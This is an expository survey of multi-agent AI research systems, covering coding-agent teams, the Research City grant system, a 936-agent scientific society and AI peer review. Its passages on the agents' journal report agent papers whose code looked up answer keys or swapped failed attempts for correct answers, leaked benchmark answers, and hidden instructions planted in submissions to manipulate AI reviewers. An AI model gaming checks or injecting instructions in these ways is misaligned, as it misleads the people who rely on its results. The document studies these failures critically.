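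Most real jobs contain both kinds of work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) studied one such job, in which agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy that they could run but not read. A lead could delegate planning, writing code, testing, or all of these. The most cost-effective choice was to delegate only the planning, which here meant trying out the original program's commands and recording what they did. The lead then wrote and tested the code alone, which matched the score of full delegation at half the cost.

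The rule explains this. Ten helpers can try ten commands without getting in each other's way, but separately written pieces of code have to fit together. In Samway and colleagues' tests, the benefit of adding code writers levelled off after four. Delegating the writing worked best on another benchmark, which supplies the file layout and the outline of every function. These specify in advance how the pieces will fit, much as the 60 prepared statements did for the Fermat group.

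### What a fair comparison holds equal

A group of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, which may account for part of any gain. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, cite a report by Anthropic that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in its research system's performance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and groups the same number of thinking tokens and found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several linked steps.

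The theoretical argument there concerns information lost in messages. If a helper reads a text $X$ and sends the lead a summary $M$, the summary cannot carry more information about the correct answer $A$ than the text did:

$$I(A;M) \le I(A;X)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that reads $X$ itself avoids the loss if it can use everything it has read. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* notes that models often cannot, because relevant details get lost in a long context. A good summary may then be more useful than the full text.

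Kim and colleagues set equal limits on reasoning for single agents and centralised groups, but the groups must have used roughly three times as many tokens in all, because they had almost the same average success rate and about a third as many successes per token. This weakens the case that structure alone produced the gain on financial analysis. It also makes the losses on PlanCraft more convincing, since the groups did worse there despite using more tokens.

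Lyu and colleagues had agents build whole programs, either alone or with permission to delegate to others, and compared the results both at equal cost and at the end of the run. Across three generations of OpenAI models, delegation added 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, one of their two benchmarks, single agents finished at 76.2% for an average of $5.69, and groups at 77.4% for $18.32. After the first $3, the single agents had reached 67.6%, while the groups were still at zero because they had not yet assembled a program that ran. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so one run of each is not enough to compare them.

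Comparisons need to match the number of model calls as well as tokens and money, because each call is another chance to notice a mistake. They also need to match elapsed time if a quick answer matters. The flaw search shows that both sides must be free to look in the same places.

Instructions can also affect the result. On the hardest programs, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.8 points from working as a group. Lyu and colleagues then added one sentence to a single agent's instructions, telling it to test the original program thoroughly before writing any code. The single agent gained 6.7 points for 50% more money, while the group had cost 275% more. Most of the apparent benefit of teamwork came from checking, which the single agent had not done enough of because it stopped too soon. GPT-6.1 Sol, two generations later, worked longer before it stopped, and the group's advantage on the same programs was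 only 2.8 points.

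## Ten thousand research agents competing for grants: Research City

In all of these experiments, people chose the task. Scientists also have to decide which questions are worth pursuing, and that decision can't be split into lemmas. Asaria and colleagues leave it to a grant system in their Research City, where a few hundred agents compete for computing time by writing proposals and a panel of other agents scores the proposals. One human sets the terms but doesn't tell any agent what to work on.

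Their premise is that large populations of agents organise themselves anyway, as the agents at OpenAI did before the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. If that is right, it is a reason to choose some set of rules, but not a reason to choose this particular set. The case for grants depends on a separate argument about who knows which research is promising.

### Why allocate instead of assigning

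Most earlier systems organise one project at a time. In Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), for example, a scientist supplies a research goal and a supervisor agent breaks it into steps for specialised agents. Some agents propose hypotheses and another reviews them. A ranking agent then runs a tournament in which agents debate which of two hypotheses is better. The results give each hypothesis an Elo rating, like those used in chess, where beating a strong rival earns more points than beating a weak one. Other agents rework the top hypotheses, and the scientist receives a research proposal to review.

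The Virtual Lab imitates a single research group. A human creates a principal investigator agent, which assembles and directs a team of specialist agents. Another agent, the "Scientific Critic", raises objections. According to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, people contributed about 1% of the words in the team's meetings. The team designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies. In laboratory tests, two of them bound to the spike protein of recent coronavirus variants.

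Both systems include criticism, and Co-Scientist also includes competition, but only within a project that a person has already chosen. A supervisor directing thousands of agents across many questions would need to know in advance which questions will turn out well. Asaria and colleagues argue, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, that this knowledge is dispersed among researchers and that much of it doesn't exist yet. For example, an agent that has just failed to reproduce a result knows something about that line of work that its supervisor doesn't. The agent can pass this on by writing a proposal or refusing to write one.

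Without any organisation, the agents would probably waste much of the pool on the same few ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which a language model generated 4,000 research ideas and only about 200 (5%) were not duplicates.

Their solution is close to Smith's contract net, but adds a review between the bid and the award. Sensors in the contract net bid with facts, such as their position, that a manager could use directly. A research proposal is an argument by someone who wants the money, so someone else has to judge it.

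### Investigators, labs and the mayor

The basic unit of Research City is the principal investigator, an agent that keeps its identity, its memory and a dated record of its work from one project to the next. Each investigator has a set disposition. Mavericks propose risky work that could turn out very well or very badly, followers extend lines of research that already show results, and skeptics propose replications and stress tests. A separate setting, risk tolerance, controls how far an investigator will stray from its lab's mandate. By changing the mix of dispositions, a designer can make the city's research bolder or more cautious without choosing topics. It is unclear how much a disposition changes a language model's behaviour, and Asaria and colleagues describe the proportions in their mix as uncalibrated first settings.

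The grants go to labs and all come from one pool of credit, measured in dollars of computing time. Proposals cost little to write and review, but experiments cost a lot, so credit limits how many experiments the city can run.

The human in charge is the mayor, who controls four things: the text of each call for proposals, the list of labs that receive it, the review, and the size of the pool. The mayor can influence the review by rewriting the judges' instructions or grading proposals alongside them. In Ostrom's terms, the investigators make operational decisions and the mayor holds collective-choice power. The first three controls consist of text, which agents could learn to write themselves if a call asked them to improve the city's own procedures. Asaria and colleagues have not run such a call, but they see the pool as the natural point of human control because it is the only one of the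 four that isn't text.

The six principles behind the design are mostly responses to known failures of agents or of human science.

| Principle | Reason | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents a purpose, not a goal | Agents that pursue a target tend to sacrifice whatever it leaves out | A negative result or a reasoned decision to stop counts as an outcome |
| Build institutions, not instructions | Rules can change what is possible, while instructions only request | Credit ledger, fixed procedure for calls, identifiable agents |
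| Allocate, don't assign | Nobody knows enough to assign research well | Calls, freedom to refuse, grants |
| Keep the population diverse | Language models have similar ideas, and groups settle early | Dispositions, different lab mandates, conferences at intervals |
| Make verification an institution | Agents produce work faster than anyone can check it | Independent judges, and skeptics who never message the agents they check |
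| Let the society remember | Shared memory speeds up research | Personal records, a library, reputation |

The team tested the first principle by asking one investigator's group for tighter bounds on the Ramsey number R(5,5), with proofs that a person could check by hand. R(5,5) is the smallest number of guests a party needs to guarantee that five of them all know each other or five are all strangers. The group found no such proof. It did not make anything up, and it reported the best bounds it could verify and where each method failed. This is encouraging, but it was one test of one group.

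Ten thousand agents in total have done research in the city, and most of them never write a proposal. Once an investigator wins a grant, it directs about a hundred agents through a fixed sequence of stages. Asaria and colleagues consider a pipeline right for this phase because the proposal has already set the research question. A few tens of projects of that size would involve only a few thousand agents, so either some groups were much larger or the total includes other work. The grant system has to handle only the few hundred investigators.

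### From a call to a replication

The mayor started the city with one direction, which was to improve pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The call did not specify a technique. After reading the literature, the labs converged on growth, which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch.

One of the first labs to win a grant measured a small gain and asked whether the compute used to train the small model should count. Suppose training from scratch takes 100 units of compute, while growth takes 20 for the small model and 80 for the rest. If the two resulting models are equally good, growth saves 20% when the small model's compute is excluded and nothing when it is included. Another lab found that the same kind of result led to opposite conclusions under the two ways of counting. The mayor wrote the later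 calls in response to papers like these.

A call consists of a brief, a budget and a time horizon. The city sets the budget aside from the pool when the call opens. Each investigator in the invited labs decides independently whether to write a proposal or decline. One of the later calls went to every lab. Investigators who decline write a complete document arguing against doing the work, and the city keeps it. If forty investigators decline for the same reason, the mayor learns that the brief may be flawed before spending anything on experiments.

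Three judges score each proposal on its own, which prevents a judge from favouring whichever proposal it reads first. The method judge assesses whether the method supports the claim, the value judge assesses whether the work is worth its cost, and the boldness judge assesses whether it is worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants until the budget runs out, and any unspent credit returns to the pool.

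One successful proposal came from a lab that had taken no part in the early work on growth. It offered to rebuild the whole training pipeline and compare the two methods under a closed budget, which counts the small model's training as part of the grown model's. At the end of a project like this, the group delivers a report that shows where every number came from. The investigators periodically present their results at a conference and read one another's papers, which later proposals can cite. The conferences are spaced out to keep the labs from settling early on one idea.

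Skeptics can then propose to replicate or refute the result. They compete for credit like everyone else, so the rules do not guarantee that anyone will check a particular paper. If the value judge thinks new work is a better use of the money, replication proposals will lose. The mayor can correct for this by issuing a call for replications, but has to notice the need first.

### What the first calls produced

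Over several calls, the labs submitted about 150 proposals, and the panel's choices led to a few dozen grants. No person intervened between the opening of a call and the first project reports.

On average, the method and value judges scored proposals within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, while the boldness judge scored them about 12 points lower. Asaria and colleagues suggest that bold proposals may be scarce or that the judge may be too harsh. Scoring the same proposals again with a modified judge could distinguish these explanations. The low scores may not have affected any grants. If the panel averages its three scores, a judge that takes 12 points off every proposal lowers every average by 4 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The low scores would matter if proposals had to reach a minimum score, or if the judge were harsher on some kinds of proposal than on others.

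The lab that rebuilt the pipeline reported that growing a model still gives better results than training one from scratch under the closed budget. Its grown model had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than the same model trained from scratch. Judging by how models trained from scratch improve with more compute, growth reached this quality with about 30% less compute than training from scratch would have needed.

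The lab ran each method three times from different random starting points. The gap between the methods was almost a hundred times larger than the differences among the runs from scratch, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But repeating a run cannot reveal a flaw that all the runs share, such as a poorly tuned baseline that makes growth look better than it is. This lab's baseline result differed considerably from the earlier lab's because it had reassembled the training text, and the advantage it found for growth was more than twice as large. The two results support the direction of the effect but leave its size very uncertain.

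The 30% figure is so far one lab's measurement. Several other labs tested the same claim without exchanging messages, and their answers differed. The mayor has opened another call to settle the disagreement.

Other labs published failures. One found that widening a model late in training made it unusable, and another found that neither of its two remedies for a demographic bias worked. A third reported that its measurement did not match the numerical prediction in its proposal. A lab loses no credit for a negative result, because the grant pays for the test whatever the outcome. This gives the agents less reason to exaggerate.

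Asaria and colleagues suggest that a planner could have ordered this experiment only if it already suspected the accounting, whereas the city only had to fund the lab that did. But the first lab had already raised the question in its paper, and a planner that read the paper could have assigned the same experiment. The mayor's calls also became more specific as the papers did. A call to settle one disagreement is close to an assignment, although any investigator may refuse it and the mayor doesn't choose who does the work. The strongest case for allocation would be a good project that nobody in charge would have thought to request. Such a project is more likely to turn up among the proposals that labs wrote for an open call with no direction, on topics unrelated to growth.

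### Comparisons and outside judges

Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with a swarm or a planner given the same amount of computing. They built the city so they could give all three the same calls and the same pool. They cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents with principal investigators, review panels and reputation produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. In the planned comparison, language models will score the papers first and people will read only those above a threshold, so people will miss any good paper the models score below it. The team also wants to measure results per dollar, the diversity of the projects that win grants, and how well the panel's scores predict later reviews.

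Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers on growth. The training runs are real experiments that could have failed to support the labs' claims, but an outside expert would also check whether the code and the comparison were sound. The Virtual Lab had a more direct check, which was whether its proteins bound to the virus.

The people reporting on the city also have a commercial interest in it. Research City runs on Primus, an automated research system from Transformer Lab. *Transformer Lab has built an AI tool to automate scientific research* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes the company as a four-person Toronto startup that plans to sell Primus to businesses. Its co-founders are Asaria, who is chief executive, and Salomone. The company describes 30 earlier Primus papers as "Masters to PhD-level", but BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus* notes that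 it gave no details of how they were assessed. A Google DeepMind team did cite one of the papers. The company's terms also forbid users to send such papers to journals for human volunteers to review. This is considerate towards reviewers, who could soon have far too much to read, but it means somebody will have to pay for outside review.

### When proposals cost almost nothing

One small call drew close to a hundred proposals. Human scientists write fewer because each proposal takes them weeks, while an agent needs almost no time to write one.

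It is disappearing for people too. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, an article from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, and that applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. The researchers who compiled the figures think that AI played a significant part. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) found evidence that AI tools had enabled individual investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, and now accepts at most six per investigator per year.

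A cap of this kind would do little in Research City, where each investigator already answers a call with one proposal or one refusal. The hundred proposals came from many investigators, so Asaria and colleagues consider a cap per lab instead. Any cap also needs stable identities. In Research City, the mayor decides which investigators exist, so nobody can avoid the limit by creating more. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for open networks in which agents from different organisations join research projects. Such a network would have to verify identities for a cap to work.

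Having too many proposals is a problem even when agents do the reviewing, partly because judges make mistakes and a larger pile contains more proposals that they overrate. Suppose the panel's scores have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among ten equally good proposals, the top score will be about 7.7 points too high on average, and among a hundred it will be about 12.5 points too high. Unless the extra proposals include better ideas, the winners will increasingly be those the judges overrated. The mayor also has limited time. A call to a few hundred investigators produces a few hundred documents, counting the refusals, and the refusals are useful only if someone reads them or trusts a summary.

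Asaria and colleagues also list an application cost and a quick triage before full review. The British public funder UKRI is testing triage too, letting staff reject applications before they reach reviewers. It is also expanding distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. That would be risky in Research City, because agents would be judging proposals that compete with their own.

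A funder can also hold a lottery before the review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* describes a German programme in which the number of winning tickets determines how many reviews the funder will need. This saves a lot of effort when the reviewers are professors, but much less when they are agents, and it rejects good proposals unread.

### Early winners

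Asaria and colleagues expect early winners to gain an undeserved advantage once reputation affects grants, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a human competition in which applicants just above the funding line later received more than twice as much money as those just below it. The two groups can hardly have differed that much in ability. Winners had more resources for further applications, and losers stopped competing.

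Something similar could happen among agents even if they don't get discouraged. An investigator that wins a grant ends up with a project in the library and results to cite in its next proposal, while one that doesn't has only a rejected plan. The effect would also depend on what counts as success. If a well-executed negative result does not improve an investigator's reputation, skeptics will lose standing even when they do their job well.

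The mayor can hide reputation from the judges. If the judges can see it, a lottery decides among proposals near the funding line. The lottery idea comes from Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, who argue that reviewers can't rank proposals accurately enough to identify the best. They propose a lottery among the applications that reviewers judge most meritorious. Research City's version is narrower, since the top proposals would still win outright. It would also help research on the city itself, because chance separates winners from losers near the funding line, so comparing the two groups later would show what the grant did.

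A lottery may bring in even more proposals. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the Academy has since 2022 awarded small research grants at random among the applications that pass a quality threshold, which about 60% do. More awards went to researchers of Asian and Black backgrounds, and the number of applicants rose by about 70%. General growth in applications may explain some of that rise but probably not all of it, since RoRI gives an increase of only 14% for the Academy's postdoctoral fellowships. A mayor who introduces a lottery would be wise to cap proposals per lab at the same time.

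### Collusion and a borrowed experiment

Investigators and judges never exchange messages, so they cannot arrange a favourable review directly, but indirect ways remain. Asaria and colleagues point to pricing agents that kept prices above the competitive level even though they could communicate only through prices. In simulated markets, software that enforces rules against collusion has worked better than instructions, but it has to recognise collusion first. Even without coordination, if judges and applicants run on similar models, the judges may favour proposals that resemble what they would have written.

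Asaria and colleagues report one breach, which came through shared equipment. An agent listed the jobs running on the common computing system, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the measurements in its project. The city had kept the labs' identities separate, but their experiments ran on the same infrastructure, which the rules did not cover. Checking that each number came from an actual run would not have caught the error, because the measurements were real but belonged to another lab. The breach also matters for the dispute over growth. Several labs count as independent tests because they never exchanged a message, but an agent that can see another lab's jobs could use that lab's results without any message.

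## 936 research agents reviewing one another's papers

The judges in Research City score plans before any experiment runs, but somebody also has to check afterwards whether the results support the paper's claims. In the second half of 2026, 936 agents in 35 laboratories did much of this checking themselves. Over twelve weeks they wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and started a journal. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published the results that November in *A Society of AI Scientists*. Agents judged papers poorly when they only read them, but checks that used a paper's code and data found serious faults.

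### An earlier trial with three AI reviewers

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference with AI agents as both main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was organised. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) read each of the 253 complete submissions and scored it from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

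The three models had the same instructions but very different standards. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. On the papers that people also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 2.73 points, and GPT-5's by 0.91. Gemini described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had shown only the favourable ones. A generous reviewer lets more papers past a fixed threshold. If Gemini had scored papers as the other two did, the average score would have been about half a point lower.

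The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48. Good reviewers should agree about which papers are good, so this correlation doesn't necessarily mean the models made the same mistakes. Measuring shared mistakes requires papers with known faults. The conference also could not show how many good papers the models had rejected, because the experts read only those above the threshold.

Some of the most useful checks were programs that did not judge the papers' quality. One searched the web for every cited work, and only 44% of the submissions passed with nothing suspicious. Another found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. The risk of manipulation is larger than those two cases suggest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that in an experiment called BadScientist, AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers up to 82% of the time, depending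 on the configuration.

A later trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave the reviewing system coding and web-search tools. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, in a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Such preferences don't prove that the reviews were correct, but the system also caught more planted errors than the underlying model did alone.

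### Thirty-five laboratories and a ledger

The 936-agent study grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that people supplied hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. They posted papers to a shared preprint server, a site for work that no journal has yet reviewed, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Topics ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (בליזובסקי, 2026). Most experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough that other agents could check the results by running the code.

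Each study came with its code and raw data. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from, so an agent that doubted a number could open the file instead of asking the author.

Agents used the files to recompute headline findings and, Maier reports, reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents did not make up those numbers, but they can still misinterpret a number that matches its file. At one point, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and interpreted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Checking the ledger cannot reveal this mistake, because the errors really are in the file.

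Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 issued public corrections to their own claims before publishing. They made 32 such corrections, often only hours after announcing a headline result. Across all laboratories, only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. A rule contributed to at least one of these habits, since agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Maier nevertheless describes such habits as having appeared without anyone imposing them.

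### A journal that agents ran

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with an agent as editor. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, less than four cents each. At that price it could easily have afforded ten reviews of every paper, but more reviews help only if the reviewers can tell a sound paper from a flawed one.

The journal's best-documented discoveries of faulty papers came when its usual review procedure had stopped. The referees ran out of credit, so the editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found that the code of all three did not match the paper's claims. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

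A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent withdrew its own paper, having audited it and found leaked benchmark answers. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. Nobody had to force the correction, because the author accepted the evidence. If an author refused to withdraw a paper, a procedure would have to give somebody the authority to decide.

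### What referees miss when they only read

The journal's ordinary referees saw only the text of a paper. They reviewed 16 drafts that each had a known flaw and caught it in 11. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though these disclosed the limitation. In the editor's words, the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

This makes an objection almost worthless as a signal. Suppose that half of the drafts an editor receives are broken. After a referee objects, the probability that the draft is broken is

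$$\frac{11/16}{11/16 + 10/16} = \frac{11}{21} \approx 52\%$$

so the editor knows hardly more than before. The referees did understand the weakness, and a disclosed weakness may still be a good reason to want a better experiment. What they could not judge was whether the paper was honest about it.

The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 16 pairs of drafts, but a separate test had a very similar result. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden faults in the methods of AI-written research. Half of the cases were faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Auditors with only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, and those who also had the files from the research process, 81.5%. If we count an objection to a corrected draft as a mistake, the journal's referees were right in 17 of 32 cases,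 or 53.1%.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also compares an automated paper reviewer with reviewers that can see the underlying files, and concludes that the automated reviewer's scores cannot be trusted on their own.

### Turning criticisms into tests

A guest editor of the agents' journal wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' criticisms against the data authors had deposited.

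| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The 69% is the share of known flaws that referees found by reading (11 of 16), while the 49% is the share of their major criticisms that scripts then showed to be fatal (77 of 156). Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show whether reading or running code works better. The referees' labels were useful, since major criticisms overturned a conclusion more than twice as often as minor ones. But an editor who tested only the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 fatal ones.

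These scripts overturned many conclusions even though the audits reproduced every claim they tested, because the two checked different things. The audits checked whether the saved files gave the reported number. The scripts tested criticisms, which usually concern something else, such as a missing comparison or another explanation for the result, and so require a new analysis. Writing a script also takes judgment, so a badly written one could wrongly overturn a conclusion.

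*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested more carefully whether running code helps a reviewer find errors. The study planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. It compared a single reading by a model with a review by an agent that could also run programs, using the same model and the same detailed instructions for both. In astrophysics, the single reading caught 53.3% of the errors and the agent caught 61.0%. The gain came from mathematical and numerical errors, which a script can check. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer mathematical and numerical statements to check, the difference was too small to be significant.

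These scripts checked only what the papers stated, such as whether two numbers agreed, and did not examine the papers' code or data. That probably explains why the gain is so much smaller than in Luo and colleagues' experiment. A paper's numbers can all agree even if its code replaced failed attempts with correct answers.

A reviewer may not use the tools it is given. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same agent only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no scripts and caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. Even with the detailed instructions, it never opened the cited papers, although it had access to them. The team's own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve those papers, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with the agent's 26.7%. Retrieval may not explain the whole difference, because Skepthical also combines models from three companies.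 It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed able to recall the literature without retrieving it.

A reviewing procedure should therefore require the check and record that it was done. For a paper with code, the procedure could make the reviewer rerun the main experiment and attach the output before its verdict counts, though this would cost more than four cents.

### Shared blind spots

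Many of the 936 agents ran on the same model families, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots. If two-thirds of a population run on Claude and a journal picks three referees at random, all three will run on Claude about 30% of the time. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a reviewing agent usually comes from the same model family as the author.

Using several models together catches considerably more errors than using one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Combining systems would also add up their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

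In all seven of the errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A reader can recognise a wrong number, but has to know what should be there to notice an omission. The files behind a study could help. If a paper describes three experiments and its folder contains five, the reviewer can ask about the other two.

### Null results and new ideas

The agents were much worse at interpreting results than at reporting them. Maier reports that in 68% of 552 abstracts with null results (no statistically significant effect), the agents treated the result as proof that there was no effect. This is a mistake because small studies often miss real effects. For example, a method that is right 60% of the time, tested on 50 yes-or-no questions, will fail to do significantly better than coin-tossing in about three tests out of four. The agents' journal also flagged exaggerated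 claims in about three-quarters of its submissions.

But the agents' papers scored well for stating their claims carefully. Ahmad and colleagues had two Gemini models compare 202 agent papers with 202 similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.08 points higher on matching claims to evidence and 2.01 higher on experimental rigour, but 0.39 lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance.

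Perhaps the human papers exaggerated even more, or the judges mistook cautious wording for careful reasoning. Text-only judges are poorly suited to deciding this. All 21 configurations that the researchers tested failed a simple check that used text with scrambled words. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and AI judges agreed only weakly with those ratings. A gap of 0.39 points on such a scale does not establish much about novelty in either direction.

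The agents' overall advantage over humans came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating research. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not score significantly differently from human ones. The first laboratory's procedure seems to have made the difference, though nobody assigned agents to laboratories at random to test this. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) overgeneralises when it summarises the study as showing that agents produced more rigorous research than humans.

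A second comparison depends less on general impressions of quality. It covers the agents' most popular topic, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

| Share of papers that | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

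Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves. The comparison with human papers is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the human papers had all been accepted by leading conferences, which favour new methods, while the agents' server also held work that no journal had selected. Selection could easily account for part of a gap this size. But the agents also built little on one another's work, since their chains of citations were no deeper than chance would produce.

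### Seven principles for AI institutions

Törnberg uses research on human institutions to derive seven principles for groups of agents, with science as his main example. The 936-agent study is relevant to several of these principles, although it was not designed to test them.

| Principle | Application to a journal | Evidence from the 936 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | Those who submit papers must also review | Untested |
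| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors keep their authority by performing well, and authors can appeal | Untested |
| Functional differentiation | Judge soundness separately from significance | Partial support |
| Epistemic pluralism and independence | Use reviewers from different operators and model families, and record their views before they see one another's | Support for independence |
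| Institutionalised criticism and correction | Reward replications and challenges, and revise the record | Support, mainly where reviewers can use code and data |
| Human direction and delegated autonomy | People set the goals and agents choose the methods | Untested, because all the laboratories worked roughly this way |
| Institutional learning and adaptation | Compare rules by experiment and change them | Slight support |

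The study most strongly supports criticism and correction. Agents withdrew or corrected claims when they saw evidence against them, and testing the referees' criticisms exposed many wrong conclusions. The study also supports keeping agents' judgments independent. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. The shared blind spots are also a good reason to mix model families, but the direct evidence that this works comes from Litvak.

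The only evidence of institutional learning comes from the change that gave negative results equal credit. Agents cited those results more evenly afterwards, which is encouraging, but other things may have changed in the same weeks. The journal didn't exist long enough for anyone to revise its rules and measure the effect.

Human journals usually combine soundness and significance in one decision, partly because they have limited space. Törnberg would publish anything that meets the standard of evidence and use significance only to decide what readers see first. The 936 agents' results support this separation, because a single score would mix soundness, which agents judge fairly well, with significance, which they judge badly. Another agent can test the soundness of many findings by running code, but it can't establish their importance that way.

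The separation also has a drawback, because more null results would enter the record and the agents misread most of theirs. A journal that checks only the numbers would publish many papers that wrongly conclude that something has no effect. Reviewers assessing soundness must also check whether the conclusion follows from the result, for example by requiring authors to state how large an effect their study could have missed.

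### Reviewing as the price of submitting

Törnberg has built a journal along these lines, called MoltJournal. According to *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science (Torres, 2026), it has no editor-in-chief, and software enforces five rules. Agents must earn credits by reviewing before they can submit a paper, and a review earns credits only if an editor judges it adequate. Review panels combine different model families where possible. Anyone can download the log of submissions, reviews and decisions.

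The credits are meant to prevent free-riding, where agents submit papers and leave the reviewing to others. Credits belong to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agents, so replacing an agent with a fresh copy does not cancel what the operator owes. In Törnberg's scheme, a submission requires more credits if it needs more evaluation. If a paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, its operator must first supply three adequate reviews. The number of reviews therefore keeps up with the number of papers, however fast the agents write.

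But the credits will do little to discourage bad papers while reviews are so cheap. At the price the agents' own journal paid, three reviews cost about 11 cents, so an operator could earn the credits to submit a thousand weak papers by producing three thousand quick reviews for little more than $110. Only the editor's judgment of whether those reviews were adequate would stand in the way. Törnberg recognises that credits can encourage superficial reviews and collusion, and suggests having the reviews themselves reviewed. But a second reviewer that also only reads may be no better at telling a sound objection from a merely plausible one. Paying credits only for reviews that include a rerun of the code, or a test of a specific criticism, would raise the cost of submitting papers and make the reviews more meaningful.

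Törnberg designed and operates MoltJournal, a not-for-profit project, and declares this as a competing interest. He presents the journal as an illustration of his principles and gives no results from it. To get results, he proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules and giving them manuscripts with known errors. The 16 broken drafts and their corrected versions would make a good first set of manuscripts. Researchers could give them to agents that must review to publish and to agents that review voluntarily, and count how often each group tells the two versions apart.

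## Voting and structured deliberation: how a group of agents reaches a decision

A journal with three reviews of a paper has to turn them into one decision. Agents4Science averaged the scores, which let one model's generous scores lift papers over the threshold. Other groups count votes, or have the agents discuss until they agree. On questions with a definite answer, agents that vote without talking to each other have so far done about as well as agents that debate, while using far less compute.

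### Seven agents and three options

Suppose seven agents want to explain why an experiment failed, and each ranks three explanations.

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

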